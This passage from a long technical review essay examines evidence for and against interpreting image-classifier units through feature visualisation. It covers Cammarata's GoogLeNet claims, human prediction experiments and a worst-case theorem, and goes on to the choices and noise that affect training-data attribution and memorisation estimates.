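The pool table serves the same purpose here as the spoon did for the dog-fur channel. It has a corner but no whiskers or headlights, so neither "cat" nor "car" explains the response. The round shapes at the other end of the range also support the new reading, since there is no particular reason for roundness to inhibit a unit that merely detected both cats and cars. Cat legs are harder to explain, unless the unit responds to the angle between them. This evidence comes from a few well-chosen images. A stronger test would measure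 the unit's response to plain Vs of different widths and orientations, and compare its responses to cats whose faces form a V and cats whose faces don't.

On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay. According to HeadTopics, the new version describes the unit as still detecting cats and cars, with the V as the feature underlying both. This claim is more modest than the original. A pure shape detector would respond to any V about equally, but under the revised claim the unit may respond more to a V that belongs to a cat. On this reading, 4e:55 is no longer polysemantic but has several facets that share a shape. The revised claim is easier to believe but harder to refute, because a cat that activates the unit without an obvious V now counts less clearly against it.

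In a passage quoted on thezvi, Cammarata lists five reasons why a unit may seem to have no single explanation: poor tools, poor explanations based on those tools, poor learning by the network, a process he calls recursive generalisation, and superposition. He thinks the first four account for most of what researchers had attributed to superposition.

The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes a fault in the tools. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so a search for the highest activation also picks up whiskers and fur, which researchers mistook for the unit's subject. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the search stayed closer to the way real images activate the unit. They also looked at what inhibits it, much as Hesse and colleagues did for other networks. Yet Cammarata, by his own account, saw the V in the old images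 within seconds. For this unit at least, the pictures seem to have been good enough, and the problem was that researchers habitually described them with the names of objects.

The same habit may explain the second example from 2020. 高 reports that Cammarata's team traced the car signal with gradients and switched off units to see what changed. They found that the supposed dog units detect an object with two matching sides facing the camera, whether a dog or a car. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which would explain why images synthesised for these units show dogs. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such pose units in the network.

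Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, adds that no later unit reads out the combination that was supposed to store the car feature. This matters more than the new label, because storing a feature in superposition is useful to a network only if something can recover it. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

### What a better architecture changes

Cammarata recalls that almost none of the units in GoogLeNet's last layer were easy to interpret when he first studied them. He now blames the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow, and says the weak tools of the time made the result look even worse.

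To test this, he trained a version of the network with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements. He reports that 99 to 100% of the units in its last layer are easily interpretable, and he names ConvNeXt as an example of the modern designs that gave such results. Since the size stayed the same, a shortage of units can't by itself explain why the old layer was so hard to interpret.

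Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together because they lack room, as superposition proposes, the smallest ones should have the strangest mixtures. Instead, they had coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate units for particular kinds. This is his most direct evidence against superposition in image classifiers.

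Both results depend on what counts as "easily interpretable". The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues studied would have counted as interpretable based on its top 60 images, although most monarch images ranked below those. A figure close to 100% means that people can find a plausible theme for nearly every unit. It doesn't measure how much of each unit's activity the theme covers.

When a unit does cover several things, Cammarata attributes this to recursive generalisation. During training, the unit grows like a branch sprouting smaller branches, each close to something it already detects. For example, a unit that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers may spread to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and finally to green broccoli. Every step makes sense, but someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic. Cammarata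 retrained the original GoogLeNet design, followed its least legible units and found that they grew in this way.

Watching a unit during training is more informative than looking only at the finished unit, because it can show whether a new facet grew out of an old one. But almost any two things can be connected by a long enough chain of resemblances, and a person still can't predict from a picture of rapeseed flowers that the unit will respond to broccoli. Even if Cammarata is right about how such units arise, one picture of a unit is incomplete, and researchers still need to look for further facets.

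### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the essay's definition of a single-meaning unit too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This objection applies to 4e:55. "V shape" is a fairly narrow description that rules out most photographs, but "pointed things", the wording in Hindustan Times, is much broader. A broad enough description would make any unit seem to have one meaning.

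Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept part of this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They write that whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept. They therefore group a unit's activations by the role they play in the network's computation, and treat the similarity of the inputs as secondary. For 4e:55, this would mean asking whether later layers use its response to a cat in the same way as its response to a car. If they do, the V is part of how the network works; otherwise, it may only be a good description of the pictures.

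Nanda also worries, as Hindustan Times paraphrases him, that knowing some of what a unit responds to doesn't guarantee a full account, since a unit for pointed objects could take part in something quite different when another unit is active too. Activation atlases and sparse autoencoders address the same problem. Cammarata concedes that researchers still don't know how much combinations of units matter, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

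Two replies in the same summary are harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. This seems too strong for the image networks, since others can repeat the experiments comparing architectures and a range of sizes, even if the scoring is informal. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the most capable models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

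Hilton's figure is about the largest current models and provides little evidence about GoogLeNet. It is relevant because the essay extends its argument to language models and estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in one of them have a single main function. The claims about 4e:55, the car signal, the pose units and the legible last layer all concern image classifiers, and they could be true even if the larger claim is false.

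## Whether the images let people predict the network

Cammarata had seen the pictures of 4e:55 hundreds of times before he noticed a V in them, so finding a theme in a picture is weak evidence of having understood the unit. A stricter test is whether people can predict what the unit will do. Anyone who uses feature visualisation as an explanation relies on three assumptions:

1. The picture shows what drives the unit when the network processes ordinary photographs.
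2. A person who looks at the picture can tell what that is.
3. The person can then predict how the unit will respond to new images.

Most experiments test prediction directly, by asking people to choose between images. When people choose wrongly, researchers can't tell from the result whether the picture was misleading or they misread it. To test understanding separately, researchers ask people to describe or rate the pictures. To test the pictures without viewers, they compare the activations that synthetic images and photographs produce in the network.

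### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images strongly activate hidden channels of GoogLeNet. Each participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images were either all synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or all photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. They had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

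In a first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they performed close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Results were slightly better for channels picked for their clear pictures than for random ones, but not significantly.

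The synthetic images contain useful information, but the photographs, which Borowski's team included only as a baseline, contain more. One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should cover natural images, since those are what the network processes in use. This is a fair answer if the aim is prediction. However, the task also lets people succeed without knowing what the channel responds to. If all nine reference photographs show dogs, a person can correctly pick the new photograph with a dog in it, whether the channel responds to fur, eyes or muzzles.

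### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

*Feature Visualization* argued that synthesis separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely occur with them. If so, synthetic images should be most useful when a viewer has to tell, for example, whether a unit responds to a dog's fur or its eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task for this case. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, covering part of each with a plain square of 90×90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the channel more. If the photograph shows a dog, both copies show the same dog, so matching it to other images of dogs doesn't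 help.

The study recruited 323 online workers, with 50 in each of five conditions. The table compares the results with those of Borowski's first experiment. Chance is 50% in both tasks.

| Reference images | Two different photographs | Two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | – | 66–67% |
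| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | – | 66–67% |

People scored 60% without any reference images because common sense helps with the task. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Reference images of any kind added only about seven points. Careless work can't explain these results, since the study's first two authors, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher.

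Photographs no longer helped more than synthetic images in this task, which suggests that some of their earlier advantage came from matching similar scenes. But synthetic images did not help more than photographs either, although they should have had an advantage here. A large square is imprecise, since it may cover fur and eyes together or only part of either. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some trials may have been too hard for any picture to help.

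### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether newer networks are easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. They might be, because larger networks have more units and so less need to store several features in one, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The study repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million or so.

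With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. No network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every network tested with both. This includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network whose synthetic images look clean even without an image prior. Its synthetic images helped people more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, so noise is part of the problem, but they still helped less than photographs.

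Cammarata names ConvNeXt among the designs whose last layer is almost entirely legible. He asked whether people can find a theme in a unit, whereas the experiment drew units from many layers and scored people's predictions, so its results don't directly contradict him. The experiment does suggest that a newer architecture alone won't make the average unit easier to predict from its pictures.

In the standard task, the two test photographs come from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested people with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations, on two versions of ResNet-50. More worryingly, accuracy then dropped sharply with reference photographs and fell close to chance with synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, so the synthetic images barely helped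 people predict even strong activations.

One possible explanation is that the less extreme photographs show another facet of the unit, which would make the harder task unfair. The distribution of activations counts against this, because it had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of images at the top. However, the activations for two facets can overlap without producing two peaks. Either way, a person who relies on the strongest images will often be wrong about the rest, much as with the monarch butterfly unit.

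### Better pictures and better tests

The synthetic images in these experiments came from the 2017 method, and newer image priors produce clearer ones. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images from VITAL, which are made to produce activations like those of real photographs. In the hardest of three tasks, participants described a class image in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. Even at the 5th percentile, VITAL's images scored close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for other synthesis methods.

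Like VITAL's CLIP scores, this shows that the images are recognisable but not that they let people predict the network. The three tasks also compared VITAL's images only with other synthetic images, not with photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to testing prediction. It describes a version of the covered-patch task with 174 participants and three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Both the visualisation method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so the 2021 results for one method and one network may not hold for others.

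Zimmermann's team estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with a program. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) simulates the choice between two images, using only real reference images because synthetic ones had consistently scored lower in human tests. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents an automatic score for single units that correlates well with human results. The Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* shows that this score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks.

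An automatic score shares any flaw in the human test it imitates, and a later control experiment found one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 46 participants scored 53.6% on a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer.

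In 2023 the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The order reverses when each score is measured from its new baseline, because the transformer is 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. The flaw therefore matters a great deal when comparing networks. It matters less when comparing photographs with synthetic images, because in Borowski's second experiment photographs also did better than synthetic images when participants saw no weakly activating images.

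Colin and colleagues propose two tasks. Participants study a feature, then either click where they think it is active in a new photograph or describe it in words, so there is no wrong option to eliminate. A click scores 50, which counts as chance, if it lands on a pixel with the average value of the feature's heat map, and 100 if it lands on a pixel with the highest value. The study analysed responses from 377 participants and tested six vision transformers, using sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. Median click scores ranged from 71 to 86, so people could often locate a feature in a photograph they had not seen before.

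Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heat maps together, so the scores don't measure how much the synthetic image contributed. The results also concern transformers, not convolutional networks, but they suggest something relevant to any picture, that people's confidence that they understand it is a poor guide to whether they do. People were most confident when describing the features of a transformer called DINOv2, yet their descriptions of these features agreed with one another the least and their clicks were the least accurate.

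As of late 2026, synthetic images have not clearly outperformed photographs in any direct comparison among these studies. Images made with VITAL or MACO might do so if someone tested them against photographs on less extreme images, where the 2017 method failed.

### Whether synthetic images take the same path

Poor predictions could still be the viewer's fault. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, took the viewer out of the test. If a synthetic image for the "cat" logit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the layers as photographs of cats do. They checked this in GoogLeNet, using class logits because it is known what each of these should respond to:

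1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and synthesise ten images for each class logit.
2. Run these images and real photographs through the network and record all activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations for two images. Do this for two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a synthetic image with a photograph of its class.
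4. Place the synthetic images on a scale from 0 (no more alike than photographs of different classes) to 1 (as alike as photographs of the same class):

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}.$$

For example, suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and a synthetic cat image. The similarity is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1.

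Through the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was close to zero. In these layers, a synthetic image of a cat produced activations no closer to those of a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Because synthetic images look unlike any photograph, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail. They recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these sets still resembled one another much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

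A difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have different edges and colours from a photograph and still show what matters. A difference in the middle layers is more concerning because they respond to parts of objects. However, the comparison covers every activation in a layer, whether or not the logit depends on it. A synthetic image could activate the few units that matter for "cat" as a photograph of a cat does, and differ in all the others. Ruling this out would require weighting each unit by its effect on the logit. The test also covers only class logits in one network, with the 2017 method.

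A picture that passes the test can still be unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would take the right path through the layers but still mislead the viewer about what the unit responds to. Real photographs pass the test automatically and have the same weakness. The study also shows that someone with access to a network can change it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs stays practically the same.

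### What a maximum can guarantee

The most general objection is that knowing a function's highest point helps little in predicting its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. An image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function $f$ that assigns every image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the viewer the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

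Someone who ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule based on the visualisation can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualisation for which the prediction $g$ is wrong by at least that much on some image:

$$\max_x|f'(x)-g(x)|\ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

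The proof compares two units as an image changes gradually from the least activating to the most activating. Unit A stays at 0 for the first half of the change and then rises steadily to 1. Unit B rises to 1 in the first half and stays there. Both have the same lowest and highest images and values, so their visualisations are identical. But at the halfway point A's activation is 0 and B's is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

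Both functions consist of straight pieces, which a network of ReLUs can compute exactly, so the result holds for neural networks as well as for unrestricted functions. It still holds if the viewer knows that the function never decreases along the way. If the function is convex (curved upwards everywhere), the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if the limit is strict. The visualisation always suffices only for constants and straight lines in a single variable.

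Seeing the images that maximise and minimise a unit's output may not let a viewer predict its output on other images, even if the unit is linear and has only two input pixels. Suppose one unit outputs the brightness of the left pixel, and another outputs 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel. Both reach their maximum when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum when the colours are swapped. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

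In this example, a visualisation as the theorem defines it is less informative than those produced by the algorithms people use. Activation maximisation with a penalty on the length of the image returns a copy of a linear unit's weights. That copy would show that one unit ignores the right pixel and the other ignores the left. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty can make linear units predictable, but nobody has shown that it does the same for deep networks.

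The theorem also concerns the worst case. It allows any image, including static that no camera would produce, and doesn't establish how often training produces units like A and B. The paper leaves that question open, but describes the functions in the proof as simple enough for a network to learn. People's scores of 82% don't contradict the theorem, because a viewer's assumptions can happen to suit a particular unit, though the viewer can't tell from the picture alone when they do.

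The argument also applies to the most activating photographs, since two units can share the same top ten and respond differently to all other images. So it can't explain why photographs work better than synthetic images, but it is consistent with the sharp drop in accuracy for both at the 99th percentile. The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to predict, though the evidence for this is slight. In GoogLeNet, people did somewhat better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36 over 84 units), but a measure of how straight the whole search was showed no such relationship.

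### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of this and make a weaker claim for the pictures. *Feature Visualization* stated that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding on its own. On this view, researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, then test it with other experiments. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always looking at dataset examples as well.

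Zeiler and Fergus's improvement of AlexNet began this way, and so did the finding that a supposed dog channel responds to fur. Hypotheses can be useful even if most of them are wrong, as long as they are easy to test. The theorem doesn't count against this use, because it rules out guarantees and a hypothesis doesn't need one.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automate the testing. Their program groups the photographs that most activate a unit and uses CLIP to suggest a description for each group. An image generator draws pictures from each description, and the program measures how reliably they activate the unit. For one unit in a small ResNet, the descriptions included "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures of curly coats activated the unit at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for pictures of beards. On a ResNet-50, the average rate was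 86%, compared with 58% for descriptions from *CLIP-Dissect*. Some of this gain is expected because the method removes descriptions that fail the test.

Like the photographs, though, the test cannot rule out that the unit is responding to something else about the dog, because an image generator prompted for a curly coat will probably produce a curly-haired dog. Pictures of lambs or curly wigs would be more informative. These hypotheses also came from photographs alone, so they do not show that synthetic images are needed.

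Supporters also hope that the two kinds of image will work better together. The only direct evidence from these experiments comes from the covered-patch task, where a mix of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than nine of either kind. Pictures of any kind could improve performance only slightly in that task, and participants had to choose quickly. A researcher can instead use the two kinds in turn, for example by synthesising several different images for a unit and then searching for photographs that have one of their features but lack the others. None of these experiments measured whether people reach correct hypotheses sooner that way.

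## What it means for a training image to matter to a prediction

Training-data attribution, the second family of tools, starts from the leave-one-out effect, which compares a network with one retrained without a single training image. Let $S$ be the training set, $S\setminus i$ the same set without image $i$, and $\theta(S)$ the weights that training on $S$ produces. If $f(x;\theta)$ measures the network's confidence in its prediction for a test image $x$, the leave-one-out effect of image $i$ is

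$$\Delta_i(x)=f\big(x;\theta(S)\big)-f\big(x;\theta(S\setminus i)\big).$$

Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" with a probability of 0.84, and a network retrained without one photograph of a wolf in snow gives 0.80. The effect of that photograph is the difference, 0.04. A positive value means removing the image lowers the probability. To compute the effect, an experimenter has to make four choices that the formula doesn't specify.

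### Four choices behind one formula

The confidence $f$ can be a logit, a probability, the negative of the loss, or whether the label is right. Take the logits 4, 2 and 1 again, which give the first class a probability of 84%. If removing image A lowers them to 3, 1 and 0, the first logit falls by 1 but the probability stays the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If removing image B raises the second logit from 2 to 3, the first logit is still 4 but the probability falls to 71%. So only A matters if $f$ is the first logit, and only B matters if $f$ is the probability. Neither matters if $f$ is whether the label is right, because the predicted label doesn't change.

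Removing an image also alters the batches. *LoRIF* (2026) estimates the influence of training texts on language models. It checks its estimates by deleting a text from its batch and leaving later batches unchanged, so one batch has seven texts instead of eight. If later texts moved up to fill the gap, every following step would use different data. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) keeps the image in place but gives its loss a weight of zero. An experimenter could also put another image in the gap, but then the result depends on the replacement. Swapping one photograph of a husky for a nearly identical one would show almost no effect, even if the prediction depends on having one of the two in the training set.

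Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. A program generates both from a number called the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that the effect of removing an image with the seed fixed describes how one particular network would have turned out without it, while the effect averaged over seeds describes how the training procedure responds. A person who contests a decision by a network in use is probably asking about that particular network.

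Finally, the experimenter can retrain from scratch or adjust the finished network with a few more steps. Early in training, a network may learn something from one image that it would otherwise have learned from others a little later. The image then has an effect in a short run but not in a long one. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured both the effect of taking one more training step on an image and the effect of retraining without it. The averages of the two measures were not correlated.

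### Different choices give different rankings

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that many such disagreements arise because the numbers measure different things, rather than because the estimates are imprecise. They define an influence by the output, the change to the training data, and the training that follows the change. To keep estimation error out of the comparison, they used a linear classifier whose loss has a single minimum that a program can find almost exactly. They trained it on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, then changed one component of the definition at a time and ranked 1,000 training images by their effect on each test image. They also ran a check with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

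The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of training images that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| The two measures compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and the margin over the strongest rival logit | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Loss and logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Removing the image and raising its weight very slightly | 0.98 | – |
| Removing the image and raising its weight 10,000 times as much | 0.77 | 0.06 |
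| One extra training step and five | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One extra training step and re-optimising to a new minimum | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A τ of 0.41 means that the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The last row is the most striking, because the two measures are almost unrelated even for a linear classifier. The effect of re-optimising is computed from second derivatives, as in an influence function. The CIFAR-10 figure for removal is less informative, because the experiment used a local version of removal instead of retraining the network from scratch.

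Li and colleagues prove that measuring influence on either of two outputs gives the same ranking of training images if one output always rises when the other does. The probability of the correct class and the negative of the loss meet this condition. But the proof applies to a single starting network, and the rankings can differ when effects are averaged over several runs. Suppose the probability is 0.50 in both of two runs. Removing image A lowers it to 0.40 each time, while removing image B lowers it to 0.31 in one run and leaves it unchanged in the other. A has the larger average effect on the probability (0.100 against 0.095), but B has the larger average effect on the loss (0.24 against 0.22).

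The choice of output also affects how well influence estimates find mislabelled images. Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a fifth of their CIFAR-10 training images and used influence estimates to find them. Switching the output from the loss to the logit raised the share of mislabelled images in one method's top-ranked tenth from 54% to 83%, but lowered it from 65% to 49% for another method.

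### Training noise

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 hundreds of times. Accuracy barely varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Yet two networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images. Shuffling the data differently had a similar effect, and changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can store produced nearly as much variation.

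Removing a training image almost certainly disturbs the network's weights by more than that. So even with a fixed seed, much of the difference between the two networks may be what any small disturbance would have caused, whatever the image shows. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by restricting their method to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the weight given to each image. They note that many standard procedures don't, but can often be modified so that they do.

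Averaging over runs can separate the effect from the noise, but it takes many runs. Suppose the probability of "wolf" has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.05$ between runs, and removing one image shifts its average by 0.01. With $R$ runs on the full training set and $R$ runs without the image, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. For the shift to equal two standard errors,

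$$2\times0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}=0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=200.$$

For an effect of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, 200 networks must be trained with the image and 200 without it. A single pair of runs has a standard error of 0.07, seven times the effect, and would give the wrong sign about 44% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. Even with 200 runs of each, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 400 of each. An effect half as large needs four times as many runs. The networks trained on the full set can be reused for every image, but each image needs its own 200 networks trained without it, so testing all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would require ten million networks.

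Using the same seeds with and without the image can reduce the number of runs needed. *LoRIF* does this for 50 texts and 50 seeds, which takes 2,550 runs. If the outputs of paired runs have a correlation of $r$, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-r$. But Summers and Dinneen's result suggests that $r$ may be small for an ordinary image classifier.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured how often noise hides the real effect. They used small training sets of 150 digits from three MNIST classes and 500 images from CIFAR-10, so that they could retrain without each image in turn. They trained a two-layer convolutional network from ten random starts and kept the last five saved versions from each run. For each pair of one training image and one test image, they tested whether the training image's average effect differed from zero.

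The average p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true effect were zero) was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so 0.69 suggests that the test's assumptions don't quite fit the data. Even so, the noise was larger than the effect for most pairs. When only the order of the images varied and the starting weights were fixed, the averages fell to 0.03 and 0.49. Adding a third layer raised the average for the digits from 0.03 to 0.37.

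A few pairs did have stable effects, and most of the experiments found some. Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend trusting attribution only for these pairs, but finding them requires the repeated training that most attribution methods are meant to avoid.

Noise remains a problem when experimenters remove many images at once. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports that when whole clusters were removed from the training data of image generators, models trained with different seeds agreed on the most influential cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% by chance.

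An average can also miss an effect. Suppose the probability of "wolf" is 0.7 in every training run that includes an image, but without the image half the runs give 0.5 and half give 0.9. The average is 0.7 either way, although the image clearly matters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the whole distribution of outputs with and without an image. It identifies MNIST images whose removal was predicted to change the spread of the outputs a lot but the average only slightly, and retraining confirmed this.

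### Memorised images and rare ones

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use every training run for every image. Their output is whether the label is right, and they average over the randomness of training:

$$\text{infl}(i,x)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid S]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid S\setminus i].$$

When $x$ is training image $i$ itself, this number measures memorisation. A value near 1 means that the network gets the label right only if it has trained on that very image. To estimate both quantities, they proceeded as follows:

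1. Draw a random 70% of the training images and train a network on them. Repeat this 2,000 times for ImageNet, and 4,000 times each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.
2. For each training image, separate the networks that trained on it from those that didn't.
3. For each test image, subtract the second group's share of correct answers from the first group's.
4. Do the same with the training image in place of the test image to get its memorisation score.

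With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and 1,200 aren't, so the standard error is at most about 0.017. The same networks can be used for all 50,000 training images.

Using random subsets changes the quantity being estimated as well as the amount of computation. Suppose a test image is classified correctly if and only if the training set contains at least one of two near-identical photographs. The leave-one-out effect of either photograph on the full set is zero, because the other remains. With random subsets, networks trained on the first photograph are always right, and networks trained without it are right only if their subset includes the second, which happens 70% of the time. The first photograph's estimated influence is therefore 0.3. If it had five near-copies instead of one, its estimated influence would drop to about 0.002.

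On ImageNet, 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Images with high scores were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing this 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that raised a network's accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

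| Dataset | Pairs found | Different test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the training and test images looked alike. Influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which reflects a flaw in data collection. But more than 80% of the influences were lower, and the images in those pairs were very similar but usually didn't come from the same set of photographs. Retraining on CIFAR-100 without the influential images lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%, so the influential images helped with a few similar test images and hardly any others.

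One explanation for why networks memorise training images is that image collections have a long tail of rare cases. If a training set has only one photograph of a swimming husky, a network can label another swimming husky correctly only by memorising the first. During training, the network can't easily tell such a photograph from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both.

With so many possible pairs, some could pass the threshold by luck. To check, Feldman and Zhang repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate groups of 2,000 networks, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other. They also tried a method that was 720 times faster, training one network on all the images and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. It found 38 memorised images instead of 18,099, and most of the influential pairs it found did not look alike. The earlier layers had already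 learned from every image, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer changed little.

### Effects that fade as the dataset grows

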